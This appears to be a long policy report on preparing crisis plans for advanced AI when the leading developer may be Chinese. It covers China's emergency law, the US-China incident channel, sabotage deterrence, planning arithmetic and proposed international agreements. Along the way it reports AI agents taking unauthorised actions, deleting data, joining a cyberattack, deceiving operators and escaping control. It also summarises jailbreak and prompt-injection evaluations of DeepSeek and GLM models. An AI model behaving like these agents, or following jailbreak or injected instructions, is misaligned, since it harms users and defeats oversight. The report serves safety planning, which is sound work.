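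Hospitals, power companies and other likely targets should arrange this access before they need it. During a break-in, an organisation has to show a model the attacker's code and ask how it works, and a safeguard may not be able to distinguish that request from an attacker's. Closed developers could verify such organisations in advance and give them versions with fewer restrictions. Failing that, an organisation can keep a capable open-weight model on its own servers, where it will still work if the attack cuts the network or an American company's safeguards block requests to its model.

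## When a Chinese developer is in front

If a company in Beijing or Hangzhou had the most capable AI and began to lose control of it, only the Chinese authorities could order the company to stop. Foreign governments would have to rely on China to manage the emergency and to tell them about it in time. No Chinese model had led Epoch's index by September 2026, but one more jump like DeepSeek-R1's could have changed that.

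### China's emergency system

Since the early 2000s, China has managed disasters under a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan sets out what each authority does in an emergency. The three systems are the organisations in charge, their procedures and the laws behind them. The main law, the Emergency Response Law, divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of trouble and issuing warnings, containing the damage and rescuing people, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the authorities have already used these phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics.

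Officials began to extend the system to AI in 2025. In April, two months after AI security incidents appeared in the national emergency plan, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September, a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of all of a model's inputs and outputs. The committee also added preventing loss of control to the principles in its nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework.

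China's binding rules mostly concern services for the public. Since August 2023, providers whose models could influence public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. A standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, mainly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. A company that uses a model only for its own research may never have to register it or pass the assessment, although a crisis in the crunch period could easily start with such a model.

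Zhang and colleagues, whose paper updates *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* from November 2025, want regulators to require safety frameworks, which they call frontier safety policies. To register a model, a developer would need a framework that names several danger levels above the model's current abilities and the precautions for each. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, possibly ones the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The table shows how these and their other suggestions fit the four phases.

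| Phase | Existing Chinese rules and guidance | Additions suggested in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Security assessment before a public launch; a plan for emergencies | Safety frameworks; direct lines between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Continuous monitoring of the service | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; data centres watch for AI systems copying themselves |
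| Response and rescue | Swift action by the provider, graded by severity | Suspend the model for outside users and the developer's own staff; cut off its hardware |
| Recovery and reconstruction | The provider reviews its own response | Investigations that don't assign blame; regular exercises |

Chinese regulators might well accept this, since they asked developers in a 2024 draft of their own standard to watch for models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons. But Zhang and colleagues concede that safety frameworks mainly help before an emergency, and only against dangers that tests can measure. Their new checks would come at registration, which is late for a system that has been doing AI research inside the company for months. A rule that applied once a training run passed a certain amount of compute, as California's does, would cover such a system earlier.

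Chinese authorities can act quickly when they want to. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A government vulnerability database warned in February that the agent might take unauthorised actions, and the national computer emergency team warned in March that it might delete emails and important data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This speed is encouraging, but the restrictions required little sacrifice from China. Stopping the country's best laboratory just after it had overtaken the Americans would be a much harder decision, because the government would have to choose between safety and keeping its lead, the same conflict that divides OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027*.

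Public warnings may also come late. China built its modern emergency system after the SARS epidemic of 2003, during which officials in Beijing concealed the number of cases. The system did not prevent police in Wuhan from reprimanding the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19. An engineer who sees a model deceiving its operators might face similar pressure to stay quiet, so other countries' plans shouldn't depend on a prompt public warning.

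### How careful Chinese developers have been

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Another five signed an updated version in July 2025. The original signatories promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. Under the framework, a developer should take extra precautions when a model approaches a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" can stop further development or release.

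The companies have published much less evidence that they keep such promises. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published the required safety framework. Neither had five of the other 17 signatories. Some companies may test more than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for hacking ability and self-replication without releasing the results.

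The best-known outside comparison is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win, but anyone can download R1-0528 and check the findings about it.

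Results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's refusals, which gives no sign that Chinese models had become much harder to misuse, although the researchers' methods differed from CAISI's. But Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, and Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Both companies took more care as their models became more dangerous, which makes it a little more likely that a Chinese developer in the lead would too.

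Chinese institutions have also begun to criticise domestic models. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and judged two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use such models to produce complete attack code. If the institute had access to unreleased models, it could give independent warnings that a company's managers might prefer not to give.

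Most of this evidence concerns misuse by customers. It doesn't show whether a Chinese developer would notice that its own model was working against it, or would stop if it noticed. Planners have little public evidence on either point, and the failures at American companies in 2026 are a reason not to assume that nationality is the main factor.

### The incident channel and what followed

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence",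 President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of what a duty officer would need to know. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

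In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several experts described what the plan still lacks. Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan thought it would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wanted both leaders to be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

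Triolo's first condition is the most urgent, because a fast channel is useless while the news is still inside a company. The total delay is

delay = time for the developer to notice + time to tell its government + time for the government to decide + time to send the message.

OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began. California's law would normally give a developer 15 more days to report such an incident, so 24 days could pass before the report reached a state office, which has no direct channel to Beijing. The law's 24-hour rule for threats to life would shorten this to ten days. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so its government may find out sooner. But a model that deceives its developers without breaking into anything may not count as such an incident.

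Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US-China dialogue on AI to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place.

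Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account mentions no specific limits on military systems, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement,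 but planners shouldn't rely on it until one of the governments publishes the terms.

Another weakness of the dialogue is that officials chiefly responsible for the economy run it. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first session. They can reach their presidents, which is valuable, but neither could judge in an emergency whether strange network traffic comes from a runaway AI. The channel would be more useful if it also connected China's computer emergency team with CAISI, so that specialists could compare evidence before politicians had to make decisions.

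The American and Chinese militaries have kept up their own contacts. Defence officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If an AI system built by a Chinese company accidentally attacked an American military network, these contacts could help persuade the Pentagon that Beijing hadn't ordered the attack. But progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents between the two forces has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it.

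### Beijing's objection

On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. Asked about it the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Her complaint also applies to any crisis plan that depends on the United States and its allies staying ahead of China, though she wasn't discussing such plans.

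China Daily, a state newspaper, accused Washington in its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. The editorial said cooperation should come first and competition should have limits. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), the Foreign Ministry had called in September for a fair system of global AI governance centred on the United Nations, and said it was also willing to keep talking to the United States directly.

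China has an interest in this argument, because it would gain chips if Washington dropped its controls. Negotiations at the United Nations would take years, too long for an emergency that lasts days. But the objection is easier to appreciate with the countries reversed. If China were a year ahead, promised to spend six months of its lead on safety, and asked the United States to accept Chinese rules afterwards, few people in Washington would trust that promise, however sincere. American planners who intend to use a lead in this way should expect the same reaction from Beijing, and no Chinese help in keeping the lead.

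### What other countries could do about a Chinese lead

Hastings-Woodhouse is unusual in asking for a plan for this case. Her proposed geopolitics division would follow adversaries' progress and prepare for one of them developing AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks). It would also plan for four other situations, including threats of military action and the discovery that the centralised American project's own AI poses an unacceptable risk. A separate team would develop ways to verify an international agreement.

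A government can set up either team without having its own AI project, but it needs analysts who can judge what Chinese laboratories have built in private, because a Chinese lead may not appear in public scores until months later. It also has to decide in advance how much evidence would be enough to act on. Otherwise officials will argue about this during the emergency, when some will have strong reasons to deny that the country has fallen behind. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to remain willing to give up the race if they can't win it safely. That willingness would matter most if the project were in second place, when the temptation to skip safety tests is greatest.

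#### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) set out a more aggressive response. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. They argued that if a state saw a rival approaching dominance through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. The state could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing for dominance. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

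Most of the plans in circulation depend on being ahead. This one would also work for the country that is behind, provided that it notices the rival's project in time. If its intelligence agencies have a chance h of recognising the danger in any given month, their chance of doing so within T months is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

If they had a 20 percent chance of recognising a project each month, they would recognise a year-long project 93 percent of the time, but a three-month project only 49 percent of the time. AI that speeds up AI research would therefore weaken this kind of deterrence when it mattered most. The country making the threat also needs weapons that would still work against dispersed, well-guarded data centres, and it must tell its rival clearly what would provoke an attack.

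Sabotage is a poor response to an accident. If a Chinese company were losing control of its AI, an attack might disable the staff and equipment that could still contain it, while copies kept running elsewhere. It would also be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. And the threat of sabotage would discourage Chinese developers from using the incident channel, because reporting a fault in a very advanced system would show Washington what to target. The two governments could agree not to use incident reports to plan attacks, but neither would have much reason to believe the other.

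#### Catching up quickly

American developers could instead try to overtake the new leader. If the Chinese lead is L months and American developers work v times as fast as the leader, they catch up after

t = L / (v − 1)

months. With Parrack's estimate of 1.9 for v, a three-month gap closes in 3.3 months. But a Chinese company in front would also have better AI to help with its research. If that made it 1.5 times as fast, v would fall to about 1.27 and the same gap would take 11 months to close. If it made the company twice as fast, the United States would never catch up by this route.

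Fast following requires spare computing capacity and a way to learn from the leader. American developers can easily study Chinese models as long as Chinese companies publish the weights, but a company with a decisive advantage might stop publishing them. Fast following would help most if the danger were that Beijing might use its AI to dominate other countries. If the danger were a hidden fault in the leading system, a hurried copy could reproduce the fault in a second country, so American companies would need a way to check for it before deploying the copy.

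#### Negotiating from second place

A follower can still bargain if it has something the leader needs. China is short of advanced chips, so Washington could offer computing capacity in exchange for a pause that inspectors can verify. Chips shipped to China would keep working if Beijing broke the agreement, and might extend China's lead. Renting out capacity in American data centres would be safer, because the owners could cut it off. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access might strengthen this offer, since it restricts the rented capacity that Chinese companies want.

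In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the proposed inspections, which might have kept it from catching up. If China were ahead in AI and made a similar offer, the United States could easily react the same way. It would be better to work out inspection methods while both countries still think they might end up behind.

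Washington would also need to accept limits on its own companies. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said it opposed any form of "globalist regulation" that might restrain the technology (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). If China took the lead, its government could take the same position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve, although VOA reports that he still saw dialogue as a way to build confidence.

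#### Sharing safety methods

If the leading developer is Chinese, safety research done elsewhere is useful only if that developer can apply it. Sharing safety ideas with a rival has a precedent. In 1962, a senior American defence official publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. An accidental Soviet launch would have been as dangerous to Americans as an accidental American launch.

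The difficulty with AI is that some safety methods also make models more capable. Techniques for getting a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, make it a better product. Tests for deception and methods for monitoring agents and shutting them down carry less of this risk, so they are a sensible place to begin. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments discuss a related subject, what developers must do before they release a system. That would give each side a reason to compare its tests with the other's.

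Sharing methods needs less preparation than the other responses. Governments would have to tell researchers which methods they may discuss with Chinese colleagues, because researchers could otherwise stay silent for fear of breaking export rules. A method developed for one company's models may fail on another's. Researchers outside China can check this now by trying their methods on the open-weight models of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and can publish the results in Chinese without waiting for an agreement between the governments.

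## Writing plans that work whoever leads

A plan written for one company can include details that a general plan has to leave out, such as which manager can stop a training run and how to reach the staff who monitor the models. Those details are valuable if the company is in front when the crisis comes and nearly useless if it isn't. Suppose a tailored plan is worth V if its leader assumption holds, which has probability p, and w if it doesn't, while a general plan is worth G either way. Tailoring is better on average if

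pV + (1 − p)w > G.

Suppose a tailored plan is worth 10 if its assumption holds (V) and 1 if it fails (w), while a general plan is worth 6 either way (G). The two plans are then equally good when the probability p that the assumption holds is 5/9, or about 56 percent. At 50 percent the tailored plan is worth only 5.5, so the general plan is better, but at 90 percent the tailored plan is worth 9.1 and is the better choice. Both probabilities are realistic, since the company in front still led a year later on 10 of 20 past dates, while an American company led on all 20. The values are illustrative, but they favour writing a plan around American law and institutions while leaving the name of the company open.

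The answer can change if the less likely case is the more dangerous one. A government may hear late about a runaway system abroad and have no power to stop it, so good preparation could make more difference there. If it makes k times as much difference, tailoring is better only if

p / (1 − p) > k × (G − w) / (V − G).

With the same values, k = 3 raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.79, and k = 8 raises it to 0.91. At k = 8, even a planner who is 90 percent sure who will lead should write the general plan.

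Planners can also write a general plan and add an annex for the most likely leader. If this combined plan is worth 8 when the assumption holds and 5 when it doesn't, it beats both other plans for any p between one-third and two-thirds, provided the two cases are equally dangerous.

Governments can change p as well as estimate it. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that export controls can make it harder for China to catch up, and recommends planning for several futures instead of one. If the controls raised the chance of an American lead from 80 to 90 percent, the United States would still need a plan for the other 10 percent.

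### Starting from what a government can do

Official planners usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top of the list. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Its example is Britain's risk register, which put an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they were of little use against COVID-19.

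Their alternative is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. They begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three features with two possible values each and look for a scenario to fit every combination, which gives up to eight scenarios. The features for loss of control are whether access to the dangerous ability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. Choosing the features beforehand makes it harder to fill the list with one familiar threat. In an earlier American set of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism.

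The team then rates each capability in each scenario. A capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on separate three-point scales, so a government can apply its own decision rule. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious damage. Another might count only those that change the outcome of a crisis, or only those with no substitute.

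In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, where mobilising institutions counted as decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. Coordination therefore looks like a good first investment, but somebody still needs the power to switch the model off.

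In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each of those 12 were ready 90 percent of the time and they failed independently, a government would have all of them ready only 28 percent of the time. Preparing in small steps is therefore much harder for loss of control than for a biological attack, where few of the capabilities were essential.

These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings are the team's guesses about actions governments have rarely taken, and the team assumed a generally competent government. The method also doesn't specify when to act.

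For a planner worried about the leader assumption, the larger gap is that none of the features varies the developer's country. The closest feature is whether an ability is concentrated, but a concentrated ability could be in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Adding a fourth feature, whether the developer is within the government's jurisdiction, would double the scenarios of each kind from 8 to 16. That would be a lot of work, since the existing table already has 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations to rate. It would be less work to rate a capability twice only if it requires legal power over the developer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing what different countries could do as a related next step, because cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are.

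### Changing the instructions

Many existing plans need only modest changes to work for more than one leader. The examples below are typical instructions, not quotations from any company's plan.

| Instruction that depends on the leader | More general version |
|---|---|
| The leading company stops its model and calls Washington | Whoever runs the suspect model stops it and calls the lead agency in that country |
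| Act when our best model can carry out a network attack | Act when any model can do so in an agreed test |
| Test new models from companies that have signed an agreement | Also test important foreign and open-weight models as soon as they are available |
| Use our safety methods on our own models | Publish methods that another developer could use, with their costs |
| Keep a list of contacts at American companies | Keep contacts in several countries and check them every three months |
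| Rehearse a crisis at the expected leader | Repeat the exercise with a different leader |

A plan that assigns duties to roles has to distinguish a model's developer from its operator. In the Kimi K3 incident in Britain, Moonshot had built the model but someone else was running it, so a plan that told officials to call Moonshot first would have wasted time. The operator should contain the system, the developer should explain how it works, and a company with a similar model should help investigate.

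Someone in government must also be in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis, which requires few resources. IFP wants the US Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, with CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the main source of expertise for other agencies. Neither arrangement depends on who has the best model.

Planners can borrow triggers from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Its eight criteria sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that justify an alert, and those that need no international response. An incident escalates immediately, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone has taken a model's weights, or the developer has lost control.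 Other incidents escalate if they are severe enough and containing them requires several countries. A near miss can lead to an alert.

These triggers describe what happened, so they apply equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek. They fit open-weight models less well, because nobody needs to steal the weights and the developer has already given up control. Planners should add a trigger for the release of an open-weight model that testing shows to be dangerous, and ask whether the operator, as well as the developer, has lost control.

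It is also safer to tie a plan's actions to what AI models can do than to a date. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which would leave the United States about four months to prepare. But in Anthropic's exploit-writing tests, GLM-5.3 was already close to Mythos Preview when its weights came out at the end of August. IFP may still be right about longer attacks, but a power company that scheduled its improvements for December would have been late for some of the danger. If it had agreed to act on a test result instead, it would have started when the results came out.

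Such a trigger needs a common test and someone to run it. Developers' published danger thresholds differ considerably, and Mengesha and colleagues say nobody can reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. IFP recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and has previously proposed a staff of 184. It also wants CAISI to place some staff inside frontier companies. Those staff would give earlier warning about American models, while the testing budget would also cover any foreign model CAISI could download or buy access to. A planner who is unsure who will lead should therefore protect the testing budget first.

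Publishing a safety method helps only if another developer can use it. A research paper may not be enough for a company with different models and less computing power. Researchers could also publish working code, test results, and the share of computing power the method uses. They should hold back details that would mainly help a model or an attacker evade the method, and share those privately with developers who need them.

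Contacts are easy to maintain but slow to build. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, which found that responders built their networks only after each crisis had begun. A government could instead review its contacts with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators now. The new US-China channel would be one of these contacts, but a crisis in Abu Dhabi or Paris would require others. Countries can also share their scenarios fairly easily, because the scenarios contain no secret intelligence.

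### Specific actions, several possible leaders

One objection to general plans is that they are too vague to carry out. Many are, especially those that only tell governments to cooperate or companies to act responsibly. But a plan can leave the developer's name open and still be exact about everything else. For example:

*If any model completes the agreed network-attack test without help in at least 5 of 20 runs, the lead agency will warn every hospital and power company on its list within 48 hours. It will ask the developer to delay any release of the weights, and will give defenders access to the best model available to them.*

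The numbers are invented, but officials could carry out this instruction and check afterwards whether they had. It is more specific than many plans that name a company.

The objection is stronger for actions that require legal force, because those depend on where the developer is. But planners don't need a separate plan for every developer, since three branches cover most cases. If the developer is within the government's jurisdiction, officials give it orders. If it is abroad, they contact its government and protect targets at home. If the weights are public, they work through hosting companies and fix the software that attackers could exploit.

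Having several ways to limit the damage also makes a plan less dependent on any one assumption. A plan with three steps that must all succeed, each with an 80 percent chance, works 51 percent of the time. If the plan instead has three alternatives and only one has to succeed, it works 94 percent of the time, even when each has a 60 percent chance. Both figures assume that the parts fail independently. Real alternatives often share a weakness, such as relying on the same few experts, so planners should look for alternatives that use different people and powers.

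Some important details will still be specific to one company, such as the instructions for shutting down its training systems safely, which only its own staff can write. Those instructions can go in an annex that the company keeps up to date, and several leading developers could each prepare one. When the leader changes, an annex is much easier to replace than a whole plan.

### Rehearsing with another leader

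Many scenario writers already vary who benefits from advanced AI. In 2025, RAND explored eight long-run outcomes of developing AGI, asking how centralised or decentralised development might help or harm the United States. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens American rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and others trail behind. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large AI malfunction.

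These outcomes help planners avoid assuming that America always wins. They don't directly specify what an official should do in the first week of an emergency, but planners can work backwards from them. For "Cold War 2", they could ask when Washington would first notice that a Chinese developer had passed the American ones, and which existing plans would stop working that day. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, likewise concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years.

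Exercises with live players can show how much their advice depends on their beliefs about the race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which players recommended a US response to the development of AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who expected an advantage for whoever developed it first wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

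A direct test of the leader assumption would give the same players the same evidence of danger and change only the developer. In one version the faulty model belongs to the leading American company, in another it belongs to a Chinese company that has just taken the lead, and in a third anyone can download it. Different groups should start with different versions, because players will do better the second time from practice alone.

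Organisers can count how many steps of the plan the players carry out. If they complete nine of ten steps when the leader is American and three of ten when it is Chinese, the plan depends heavily on its assumption about who leads. Planners could also use these counts to replace their invented values for V and w with rough measured ones. They could measure G by running a general plan through the same exercise.

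*Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, invites new scenarios that change any of the assumptions behind the project's own *AI 2040*, including plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. One such scenario could drop the assumption that the United States leads.

### IFP's recommendations without an American lead

IFP chose its 23 recommendations to be worthwhile even if AI never automates AI research, or automates it safely, but they may not all be equally useful whichever country leads. The table sorts them by what each assumes about the leader.

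| Assumption | Recommendations | Value if a Chinese developer were in front |
|---|---|---|
| None about who leads | 3–5: government expertise, clear roles and intelligence; 7–14: verification, monitoring and resilience; 22–23: international cooperation | Mostly unchanged |
| The important developers follow American rules or advice | 1–2: disclosure; 6: guidelines for managing rapid progress | Lower, unless foreign companies adopt the same practices |
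| The United States is ahead and should extend its lead | 15–21: chip controls, measures against distillation, security for model weights, electricity and data centres | Varies |

Thirteen of the 23 recommendations don't need an American lead, and some would be more valuable without one. Recommendation 5 asks American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese developers and warn when their work poses an imminent danger, which would be most urgent if those developers had the best models. The proposals on resilience include using AI to repair open-source software and spending $80 million a year on early detection of new diseases. Both would protect people no matter who built the model used in an attack.

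The seven recommendations meant to extend the lead depend on it less than they appear to. Limits on chipmaking equipment would slow a Chinese developer whether it was ahead or behind, and new power stations would help American companies catch up if they were behind. Better security would protect any American model from theft. Measures against distillation would lose the most value if a Chinese company led, since it would have less to gain from copying American models.

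IFP's argument for these seven measures does depend on the lead, because it expects a longer lead to give the United States more time and bargaining power. It puts the current lead at about eight months and says that, in the best case, policy could extend it to more than two years. Stopping distillation would add about seven months, according to an industry estimate. Raising the American compute advantage from 10 times to 100 times would add nearly 11 months on the scale IFP has used elsewhere. Together with the current lead, these gains total about 26 months, so a lead of more than two years would require nearly all of both.

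IFP warns that theft could remove that lead, and that the computing power needed for a given ability may be falling at least tenfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and many more developers could afford it. The report therefore also recommends work on resilience and international cooperation. Funding that work first would be consistent with these warnings, since it remains useful if the attempt to extend the lead fails.

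### Agreements that reduce the importance of the lead

A government can prepare for whichever developer leads, or it can try to make the lead matter less. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends the second approach, through an agreement called Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan begins with a worldwide pause in training new models while the two countries declare their computing infrastructure and negotiations continue. Training then resumes under shared rules. Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the weights secret. *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains that leaked weights would help covert projects and make misuse easier.

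Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, and each would move its existing chips to data centres the other could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5 percent in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments would set a limit on AI capability and raise it at the same rate. Companies could compete below that limit, but none could pull far ahead.

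The plan also prepares for the agreement to fail. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's centres were where its rival could most easily intervene. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its own computers before the other could take them. This is one of the least convincing parts of the plan, because in a crisis either government might delay the destruction and hope to keep the computers.

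Plan A would make the lead less important once it was in force, but it relies on an American lead to begin. In the scenario, the United States has a significant advantage over China in AI and computing power in 2029. The Chinese government accepts a tie partly because it expects to lose the race. The American government accepts because it acts wisely, which Plan A assumes of it alone, while everyone else follows their normal incentives.

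A simple calculation shows why the leader's consent is the harder one to get. Give winning the race a value of 1, an equal share under an agreement a value of ½, and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let s be a country's chance of winning if the race doesn't end in catastrophe, d the chance that the race does, and e the chance of catastrophe under the agreement. The country gains from agreeing if

(1 − e) / 2 > s × (1 − d).

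| Chance of winning the race | Agreement is better, if e is 10 percent, when |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | Always |
| 50 percent | The race is more than 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe |
| 80 percent | The race is more than 44 percent likely to end in catastrophe |

The arithmetic is the same whichever country is ahead. If China had an 80 percent chance of winning, Beijing would accept a tie only if it were convinced that racing was very dangerous, and Washington would have the stronger motive to accept one. An agreement is easiest when neither side expects to win. Anthropic has argued that a long American lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. A long lead may make China more willing to talk, but it would also give Washington less reason to accept equal terms.

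Friedman makes a similar objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing to Plan A, but Washington would probably reject a deal that granted them. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

Unequal terms might bring the two sides closer. If the leader received 70 percent of the benefits instead of half, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would gain from the agreement whenever the race was more than 21 percent likely to end in catastrophe. The other country would still do better with 30 percent than by racing. But it would have to trust the leader not to use its larger share to take the rest, and the two governments lack that kind of trust.

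The leading companies may also object, and the AI Futures Project expects their opposition to be strong, since they would lose the power that a successful race would bring. Axios' *First look* reported that the authors knew how difficult the politics would be. Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter agreement. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would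 need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

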